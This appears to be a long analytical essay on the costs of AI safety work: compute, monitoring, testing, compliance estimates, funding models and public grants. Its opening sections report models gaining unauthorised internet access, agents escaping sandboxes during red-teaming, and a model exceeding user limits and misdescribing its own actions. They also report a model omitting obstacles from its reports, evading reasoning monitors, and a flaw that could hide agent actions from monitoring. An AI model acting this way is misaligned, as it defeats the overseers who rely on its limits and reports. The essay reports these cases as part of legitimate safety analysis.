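In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, exposing faults that OpenAI could repair.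 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company kept internet access blocked when training resumed.

These pauses are an imperfect measure of the alignment tax, because OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems and continuing could have led to more attacks. A less careful developer might never notice such an incident. Without monitoring, it would avoid both the 20% computing cost and the weeks of delay after discovering an incident, so part of the delay falls only on developers who look for problems.

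OpenAI also gave up a product when it announced in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also described its own actions less reliably.

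Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that always finds a way round will sometimes bypass a restriction that its user or developer set deliberately. This part of the alignment tax therefore affects persistence, which is what customers pay for.

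The trade-off isn't fixed, however. OpenAI had previously given its models very hard hacking tasks to test whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks properly, and OpenAI considered it much more capable at hacking. Research had therefore improved both skill and restraint, at least in the company's own tests, before GPT-6.1 lost some of that restraint.

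According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, OpenAI hoped to reuse the shelved model's base for later versions, so it did not lose the whole investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers got an upgrade about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October the shelved model would have come out.

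Some problems remained after the delay. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, so monitoring may become more expensive as models improve.

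Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, according to a spokesperson quoted in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), who said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. If those models can't be released safely, the companies would lose all the revenue from selling them, although they could still use the models internally.

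### Why research cannot remove some costs

A developer loses income when a filter blocks a request, whether the request was dangerous or was harmless and blocked by mistake. Better classifiers can bring the income lost to mistakes close to zero, but they can't recover the income from dangerous requests, because blocking those requests is the safety measure.

This loss is small for Anthropic's weapons filter, since few customers want help making nerve agents. It is larger for hacking, because the skills attackers use to break into a system also help its owner find the flaw first. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. It also warned that its safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Vetting customers can recover some of this business, but it takes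 staff. A laggard that doesn't refuse may also attract the customers that careful developers turn away, so it could lose more business if it started refusing.

Safety testing takes time because rare failures take many attempts to find. If a test finds no failures in n independent attempts, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a system with failure rate p passes every attempt with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 attempts without a success. In Anthropic's public contest, 339 people took a week to produce about 300,000 chats.

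Automated attacks can speed up testing, though they may miss problems that inventive people would find. Developers can also start testing during training. They can't, however, rely on results from an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra did very well at staying within its limits, but its successor had to be withheld for failing to do so.

Restrictions that protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft usually obstruct employees too. OpenAI isolated computers that run untrusted code, removed shared services and cut back permanent access rights. It did so mainly to contain its own models, but such steps also make weights harder to steal. Each change took engineering work, and a significant number of research jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to the new environment.

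Security also needs constant repair. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version, so the free, public fix protected almost nobody for months. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

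OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, which would reduce staff costs. But attackers will also have better models, so the amount of work may grow even as each task gets cheaper. Unlike refusals, good security also protects the developer's own property, so even a company indifferent to safety has some reason to pay for it.

The table sets out the main safety measures by the type of cost they impose.

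| Measure | Main type of cost | What has fallen | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Research, lost ability | Loss of ability, in the best tests | Training each new model; refusals of harmless requests |
| Weapons filter | Computing | Overhead, from 23.7% to about 1% on a large model | A new probe for each model; repeated attack testing |
| Monitoring of agents | Computing, staff | Cost of the first check on each token | About 20% of the monitored computing at OpenAI; staff on call |
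| Isolated training environments | Time, staff | Effort of finding flaws, with help from AI agents | Engineering work; paused research; no internet access |
| Tests before release | Time | Time per attempt, through automation | New tests for each model; delay when a model fails |
| Refusal of dangerous uses | Lost revenue | Income lost through mistaken refusals | Income from the dangerous uses; vetting of customers |
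| Protection of weights | Staff, time | Some routine security work | Limits on employees' access; constant repairs |

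## What safety work costs beside a training budget

Developers seldom publish what they spend on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked leading AI companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety. Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving their size, and the report shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind. xAI did not take part in the survey. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, but it may have staff that outsiders don't know about.

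Headcounts would also be hard to compare. OpenAI's list of safety teams includes researchers who study the inner workings of models, while Z.ai's covers only work such as preventing jailbreaks. Any estimate of a less careful developer's safety budget therefore has to combine old disclosures, press reports and assumptions.

### Computing for safety training

The best public figures for computing come from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They are in petaflop/s-days, each the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Teaching it to imitate answers written by people took 4.9 more, or 0.13% of the pretraining figure, and the main round of reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. OpenAI also had to train a reward model, which scores answers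 during the reinforcement learning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts this step at about 0.2% of pretraining, which brings the total for the three steps to about 2%.

Leike's guess of 5–20% for InstructGPT's whole development tax is much higher because it also includes the cost of staff and raters. The two percentages are shares of different totals, but the gap suggests that most of the money was spent on people.

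The 2% figure is too high for safety alone, since the same training taught the model to follow instructions, which customers wanted anyway. Crude refusal training takes only minutes. The figure is also old. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning and coding as well, which makes that stage much larger, and the InstructGPT numbers can't show how much of its computing goes to safety.

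### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised far more computing than this to Superalignment, a new team meant to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20% (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

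The pledge's wording made it hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the computing at the end. The pledge also covered only computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's yearly computing doubled every year and the team received 5% of the 2023 amount each year, OpenAI would keep its promise even though the team's share of the company's computing would fall to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

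Kahn's sources said the team also asked for extra processors between the quarterly budget meetings, and that senior managers routinely refused. Five said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman, but one said the team had been short of computing from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

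A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew in 2026, put the team's actual share at 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its non-profit foundation had committed an initial $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", and would invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. This newer commitment is just as hard to convert into a safety budget, because OpenAI did not say in its answer how much would go to each area.

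### Ten people and 3% of the computing

A safety team at a less careful developer would not have the public promise or the company co-founder that Superalignment had behind it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described such a team in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). In his scenario, ten employees take misalignment seriously, but the company's leaders don't and only pay lip service to AI risk. The ten can act only while leaving them alone is easier for the company than firing them. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. Their safety measures would have to be very easy for colleagues to follow, because colleagues would undo anything that made their own work harder.

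Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially, and he wanted outside researchers to develop techniques that would work on such a budget. The 3% is an assumption that readers of his post argued about. The commenter who persuaded him to use it started from a company with about 1,000 researchers, where ten people would get 1% of the computing. The commenter thought the ten could get somewhat more because the company would also want some of their work for other reasons, such as monitoring how its staff use its models.

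Another commenter thought the share would be below 1%, perhaps 0.3%, because safety staff use less computing power than the people building new models and the company would value their work less. He still believed they could do useful work with 0.3%. His stronger objection was that almost every useful safety measure makes someone's work harder. One possible exception was checking records of the company's past internal AI use.

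The reported 1–2% at OpenAI falls between these guesses, although it went to a larger team. One commenter noted that 3% of a leading company's computing was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment, which makes 3% a high figure for a lagging company.

### What the law adds

Much of the available evidence on the price of testing and documentation comes from estimates of what new laws would cost. The most detailed estimate is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, priced a draft of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament had proposed. The draft required developers of general-purpose models to test them for risks, involve independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. The estimate covers three items:

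- Internal tests would take five extra staff three months for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. Three would be legal and operations officers on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on about €425,000, the highest salary the analysts found in Anthropic's job advertisements. This comes to about €362,500. The analysts assumed that the work takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in training computing.
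- Outside tests would cost €101,162 for the same model and €410,201 for one trained with 10²⁶ operations.
- Documentation and quality management would cost €360,000 at any size. Most of that is the quality management system, which the European Commission had earlier priced at roughly €330,000 for other AI systems.

The Future Society concluded that compliance would cost 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and 0.07% for one trained with 10²⁶. It used this result to argue for stricter rules. The percentages look small partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. The total investment for GPT-4 comes to €457 million, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for the training run. Compliance would cost about €1 million, which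 is 0.22% of the investment but about 2.5% of the cost of the training run, if a euro is worth a dollar.

The estimate also leaves out safety work that The Future Society assumed developers already do, such as training a model to avoid harmful speech. A less careful developer may not be doing that work, in which case meeting the same standard would cost it more.

Other estimates for the EU are less reassuring. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs. A cost of €400,000 is about 17% of the development cost of a €2.4 million system, but only about 1% of the cost of a training run the size of GPT-4's.

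The final Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with these rules. Miles Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly meet its most intensive requirements.

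American state laws require less testing and more disclosure. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and classifies companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue as large developers, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen says the law leaves out the yearly outside audits that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required. A fiscal analysis from the California Legislature lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, but gives little information about developers' costs.

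New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Lawmakers agreed to replace the act's original compute-cost threshold with the same $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

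Rinehart (2025), in the AEI article *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take a developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $100 an hour, roughly what The Future Society's legal officers earn, the first year would cost $107,000 to $281,000. Rinehart opposed the bill as a bureaucratic burden, so he had no reason to choose a low figure. But he got the hours by asking several language models to read a draft that still required regular outside audits. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, also from AEI, calls estimates of compliance costs in general "notoriously unreliable".

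Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits. The Future Society's prices for outside tests give a rough idea of what these audits might cost, although auditing a company's procedures differs from testing its model.

### A worked budget

Suppose a laggard trains one model a year, using about 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of $100 million. That is plausible for a serious competitor, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. The laggard starts with no safety work and buys everything in the table. A second developer does the same, but its training run uses about 10²⁵ operations and costs $10 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with a euro counted as a dollar.

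| Item | Basis for the figure | $100 million run | $10 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for safety training | 2% of pretraining, as for InstructGPT | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Internal tests for dangerous capabilities | The Future Society | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Outside tests | The Future Society | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Documentation and quality management | The Future Society | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ten safety researchers for a year | Headcount from *Ten people on the inside*, at $425,000 each | 4.25 | 4.25 |
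| Computing for those researchers | 3% of the training budget | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | | **10.66** | **5.73** |
| **Share of training budget** | | **10.7%** | **57%** |

The smaller developer has a tenth of the training budget but spends more than half as much on safety work. Computing costs fall in proportion to the size of the run, but the ten researchers cost $4.25 million at either company. If B is the training budget in millions of dollars, safety work costs the larger developer roughly 5% + 5.7/B of that budget. At a budget of $1 billion, which Amodei predicted for the leading models of 2024, the share would fall to about 5.6%. It could not fall below 5%, because the calculation assumes that the two computing items are fixed percentages of the budget.

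Without the ten researchers and their computing, the total is $3.4 million for the larger developer and $1.2 million for the smaller one, or 3.4% and 12% of their budgets. This pays for roughly a one-off safety effort for each model, with nobody employed to look for new problems.

Several of these figures could be badly wrong. The salary dates from 2023, and the market for AI researchers has changed since. The Future Society also notes that pay in San Francisco is usually two to three times higher than in the EU, so a laggard elsewhere could hire ten people for much less. The ten researchers might run the internal tests themselves, which would save up to $0.64 million. But Shlegeris meant 3% of all the company's computing, including experiments and service to customers. If the training run were only a third of that computing, the larger developer would spend $9 million on the researchers'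 computing instead of $3 million, and its share would rise to about 17%.

The choice of denominator matters even more. The Future Society estimates the total investment, including chip purchases and a year of staff costs, at about €2 billion for the larger model and €234 million for the smaller one. The same safety budgets are 0.5% and 2.4% of those totals. The earlier percentages would better fit a developer that rents its computing, and these would better fit one that has bought a large cluster.

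The table leaves out costs that depend on how many customers a developer has, especially the computing for filters and monitoring. It also leaves out the costs of better security, delays and lost sales. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in 2026 could easily have cost more than every item in the table.

### Whether money explains the gap

Documentation and outside tests, the smallest items, together come to 0.8% of the larger developer's training budget, so price is hardly a reason for it to refuse them. Even the smaller developer could write a basic account of its model cheaply, because The Future Society attributes only €20,000 to €30,000 of its documentation figure to the technical documents themselves.

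Outside tests can cost less than the table assumes. OpenAI works on testing with METR and the government AI institutes in the US and UK. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had no financial ties to any of them and that it gives outside testers free use of its models where they need it. Google DeepMind pays its testers. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests of its model before release, although it employs at least ten people on safety. Even at a third of San Francisco pay, ten people would cost about $1.4 million a year, compared with about $0.4 million for the most expensive outside test in The Future Society's estimate. Price alone therefore probably does not explain Z.ai's choice, but the company may have had trouble finding a willing tester that it trusted.

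Money better explains why small developers lack safety staff. A company with a $10 million training budget is unlikely to spend $4.25 million on ten safety researchers unless its founders care a great deal about the risk. The state laws don't require it to, since its revenue would almost certainly be below $500 million. The EU's threshold depends on computing power, so a company with little revenue could face the EU's heavier duties once it trains a large enough model.

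Free safety tools would do little to reduce these costs. If someone else paid for all of the smaller developer's outside tests, its $5.73 million in costs would fall by $0.14 million. A way for two people to do the work of ten would cut its costs by $3.4 million. A cheaper training method would save at most the $0.2 million spent on computing, plus the value of any ability the model would otherwise have lost.

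Large developers can afford the staff, but a budget in dollars leaves out what they would have to give up. OpenAI could pay for 25 people, but its managers refused processors to Superalignment because processors were scarce, and any that went to the team couldn't be used to build or run products. A developer trying to catch up has even more reason to weigh that tradeoff, because it can't use engineers or processors assigned to safety to close the gap.

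## Who pays for safety research that everyone can use

A developer that employs safety researchers pays all their salaries, but if they publish what they learn, its competitors can use the results for free. Economists call published research a public good, because one developer's use of a method doesn't leave less of it for others, and the developer that paid for it can't easily stop them from using it.

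### What a developer gets back

Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop. Ten developers could use it, and each would gain $2 million from fewer accidents and lawsuits. The public would gain a further $30 million. The method is worth $50 million in total, five times its cost, but no developer will spend $10 million to gain $2 million. A grant of slightly more than $8 million would persuade one of them to develop it.

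The ten developers could also pay $1 million each, and all of them would come out ahead. But a developer that refused to pay could still use the method if the other nine funded it, so each has a reason not to pay. A developer that pays alone also has $10 million less for its next model, while its rivals get the method free. It could keep the method secret, but then the method wouldn't reach laggards.

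Careful companies publish some of their safety work anyway, because they care somewhat about harm to others and because an accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them.

Developers need no help to fund methods that improve their products, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the method in the example also brought its developer $9 million in extra profit, the total gain would be $11 million and the developer would go ahead without a grant. But research on whether a model is hiding its aims attracts few customers. Anthropic calls the returns on its safety investments unclear in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company also acknowledges that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

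### How much goes to safety now

Anthropic's prospectus gives no total for safety research, but the company has published the share of its computing power that went to safety. It was about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in one week in July 2026, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. This excludes some research that makes models safer, but it makes the 6% a fairer measure of the research that a purely commercial company would neglect.

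Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. If 6% of that $5.93 billion went to safety, Anthropic spent about $356 million on safety computing in six months, or roughly $700 million a year. This rough estimate applies one week's share to half a year, includes some internal use that isn't research, and leaves out salaries.

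Other percentages in the debate are assumptions or targets. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a leading company that initially uses 5% of its total computing for safety. Gan also cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

| Figure | Share for safety | Share of what | Status |
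|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6% | Computing for AI research, in one week | Company's own estimate |
| The same, converted | About 4% | All of Anthropic's computing | Rough calculation |
| Gan's starting case | 5% | All of a company's computing | Assumption |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Computing secured by July 2023, over four years | Promise; the team reportedly got 1–2% |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least 33% | AI research budgets | Recommendation |

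Anthropic presents itself as one of the more careful developers, so its 6% is probably higher than the share at a laggard.

### What society should be willing to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much it would be worth spending if everyone's interests counted. He starts with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in reduced economic activity to limit the disease. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

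In his model, a typical person decides how much to spend each year to reduce a single risk of human extinction from AI. The main assumptions are:

- The risk is 1% without any spending, and it arrives in ten years.
- Unlimited spending could remove only half of it.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- The rest of a typical person's life is worth 180 years of average consumption.
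- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

When spending is small, the best share of GDP to spend each year is approximately

s ≈ W − 1/(ξT)

Here W is the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP, ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years before the risk arrives. Jones reduces the value of a life to about 120 years of consumption because people will be ten years older by then and he discounts the future slightly. That makes W equal to 1% × 0.5 × 120, or 0.6. Subtracting 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, gives 40% of GDP. This is too large for the approximation to hold, and solving the full equation gives 15.8%. Spending that much would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

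The best share falls to 8.3% if the original risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if the model also includes a future population as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest. In the model, spending nothing is best when ξ × T × W is below 1. This product is 3 in the main case, but it would be 0.6 if spending were only a fifth as effective.

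The result depends heavily on how much risk each dollar removes, which Jones assumed because nobody has measured it. A mismatch in units also inflates the result. The model has no investment or government spending, so he values a life in years of consumption ($56,000 per person) but reports the answer as a share of GDP ($85,000 per person). Valuing a life in years of GDP instead lowers the main estimate to about 11%.

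Growiec and Prettner reached a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk, and they call current underinvestment "colossal". But their figure assumes that the payments would remove the risk completely, which no research programme can guarantee. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining what incentives it would have to do so.

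Even a much lower estimate would imply far more spending than there is now. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly 400 times the estimated cost of Anthropic's safety computing. That sum could go to any way of reducing the risk, and researchers could not usefully spend it all in the near future. It is also the amount that would be worth spending for the whole population, whereas a company weighs only its own gains and losses.

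### Grants so far

The UK runs the largest public programme in this area for which recent figures are available. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a fund of over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). DIGIT reported that the project also offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and access to private venture capital.

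The first round grew to £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). OpenAI committed £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. This is a small version of the arrangement in which ten developers pay $1 million each, since rivals share the cost of research that any of them can use. A government body collects the money and chooses the projects, so no company has to trust a competitor to do it.

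The whole round is worth about $36 million, around 5% of Anthropic's estimated yearly spending on computing for safety. The average grant is £450,000, which would pay for one or two researchers for a year at San Francisco salaries, or more at a university. The projects had run for less than a year by November 2026, which is too short to judge their results.

The same institute's Challenge Fund is smaller, at £5 million, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Universities and non-profit organisations can apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

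A grant for safety research helps less careful developers only if the results reach them. A funder can require open publication, but some results are dangerous to publish in full, such as a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A funder might share those details only with developers it has vetted, and the least careful developers might not pass the vetting.

Computing credits may become more valuable as AI systems take on more of the research. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of its Claude model worked on a safety research problem, forming hypotheses and sharing findings. They recovered 97% of the task's performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, so the Alignment Project's £5 million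 in credits would pay for roughly 370 such runs. The experiment covered only one problem, chosen by the company that sells the model, and the result may not carry over to questions that are harder to score. If it does, credits could replace some of the spending on researchers' salaries, which dominate a small developer's safety budget.

### Other ways to pay

Funders and governments could pay for safety research in several ways, and each buys something different.

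| Method | Who pays | What it buys | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Governments, charities, companies | Research whose outcome is uncertain | The funder pays even if the work fails |
| Prizes | The same funders, after success | A finished method | Entrants must find money to start |
| Subsidised computing | Governments, cloud companies | Experiments on large models outside companies | Recipients could use it to improve capabilities |
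| Advance purchase | A funder that promises to pay later | A method that meets a set standard | The standard has to come before the method |
| Levy on developers | Developers and their customers | Steady funding from those who create the risk | Developers may move computing abroad |
| Minimum share for safety | Developers, under a legal rule | Research inside companies, on their strongest models | Inspectors must tell safety research from capability research |

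Advance purchase suits the aim of lowering the alignment tax particularly well because the funder can make a low running cost part of the standard. A government could, for example, promise $50 million for a system that catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts and adds less than 2% to computing costs, provided that anyone may use it. But a poor standard would reward shallow solutions. If the test were only whether a model refuses harmful requests, researchers could get much of the way to passing it with ten training examples, as Xie and colleagues did.

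Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, and spend the revenue on safety research. A 1% tax on Anthropic's computing bill alone would raise about $180 million a year at its early 2026 rate of spending, five times the Alignment Project's first funding round. Less careful developers would pay the tax too, even if they did no safety work.

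A tax on processors reduces the computing available to both customers and capability research, and Gan's model compares the effects of the two reductions. Customers get less service when their computing is reduced, but new models still arrive on schedule. Reducing the computing for capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability but also means people live longer with each dangerous model. Customers also wait longer for the research race to end, when the chips it used could be used to serve them.

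Gan finds that taking computing from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research if customers would get more than 63.5% of computing once the race ends. Below that level, capability research should contribute as well. Gan notes that at least 73% of one leading company's computing spending in 2026 went on things other than serving paying customers. At a company like that, taking computing from capability research does less harm, even if customers could use all of it.

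In one scenario, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and extra safety research at customers' expense lowers it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the research lowers it to 14%. Gan presents these figures as results of assumed risks, and they also depend on an assumed relationship between safety computing and safety knowledge.

### Whether public money replaces private money

A grant does nothing for safety if the recipient would have done the same research anyway. In the earlier example, a developer that expects to gain $11 million from a method that costs $10 million to develop will accept a grant, but the grant only adds to its profit. If it expects to gain $2 million, it will develop the method only with a grant. So how much grants displace developers' own spending depends on what the funder chooses to support, and displacement should be worst for research with commercial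 value.

The British programmes partly guard against this. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* asks applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur", and it is open to academic and non-profit researchers, whose work is less likely to replace a company's own. But the rule relies on applicants to say whether the research would happen without the money, and they have an obvious reason to say it would not.

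Grants could also displace private work if few people can do this research, because a new grant may only move someone from a company to a university, or raise salaries without increasing the amount of research. Grants that train newcomers or pay for computing avoid some of this. Companies might also do less safety work internally because they have donated to a shared fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million could have come from money it would otherwise have spent on its own safety teams, and outsiders cannot check.

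Grants for safety research seem unlikely at present to replace much of the leading companies' own safety spending. The grants are too small to change the budget of a company that spends billions on computing.

### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

The other objection is that public money for safety might help developers build more powerful systems faster. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for rival states such as the United States and China, which might refuse to work together if doing so strengthened the other side. It compares four areas of research and separately cites training on human feedback as a method that improves both safety and performance.

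Shared infrastructure, such as software for running safety experiments, can also make ordinary AI research more efficient, though Bucknall and colleagues thought the additional effect might be minimal because so much similar software already exists. Evaluations don't improve a model themselves, but they can give developers a score to try to raise. Testers also look for ways to draw out a model's full ability, and some of these methods improve the product. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised performance on many tasks, and developers have since put the instruction into the system prompts of some reasoning models.

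They judged two areas, verification and shared protocols, less risky. Verification means checking claims a developer has already made, such as how much computing it used in a training run. This is unlikely to make a model more capable, though mathematical methods for proving that a system meets a specification could reveal properties its developer didn't know about. Shared protocols, such as common standards for safety frameworks or for reporting incidents, mostly record what the parties already know.

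Bucknall and colleagues reasoned from examples and did not measure how much any area had advanced capabilities, but their ranking suggests that the two objections apply to much the same research. Companies would fund methods that improve their products anyway, and those methods are also the most likely to make AI systems more powerful. A funder that wants to avoid both problems should therefore favour work with little commercial value, such as verification.

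That choice makes it harder to reach laggards, who are most likely to adopt methods that improve their products. An indifferent developer has little reason to install a system that lets outsiders check its claims, even if public money has paid for the whole design. Subsidising methods that improve products might lead such a developer to adopt them, but would also help it build stronger models. How much this matters depends on what the developer already has. A published method that most developers use adds little to its capabilities, while a new one could help it catch up with more careful competitors.

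## Free safety tools and shared tests, and who uses them

A safety tool costs little to share once someone has paid to develop it. Governments, companies and nonprofits have released dozens of free tools for testing, filtering and restricting AI systems. There is much more public information about how these tools work than about whether less careful developers use them.

### What developers can get for free

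Inspect is a test harness, software that gives a language model a set of tasks and scores the results. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it for many of its own tests and released it to everyone in May 2024. The institute's *Inspect* documentation lists datasets, solvers, tools and scorers among the parts of a test. In a hacking test, for example, the dataset might ask the model to find a password hidden on an isolated computer. The solver would let the model work in many steps, using a tool that types commands, and the scorer would check the password. Inspect keeps a log of everything the model did.

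Inspect also makes it easier to use shared benchmarks. These are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule, so results from different developers are comparable. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests that run on any model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The tests cover subjects including coding, reasoning, general knowledge and behaviour, so many measure ability more than safety.

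Besides a harness, testers need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to record and pay for calls to models, and enough computing power. In its playbook, the institute describes how it built each of these and links to any code it has published.

While Inspect runs tests that somebody has already written, Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, makes up much of the test as it goes. Anthropic's *Petri* describes the process:

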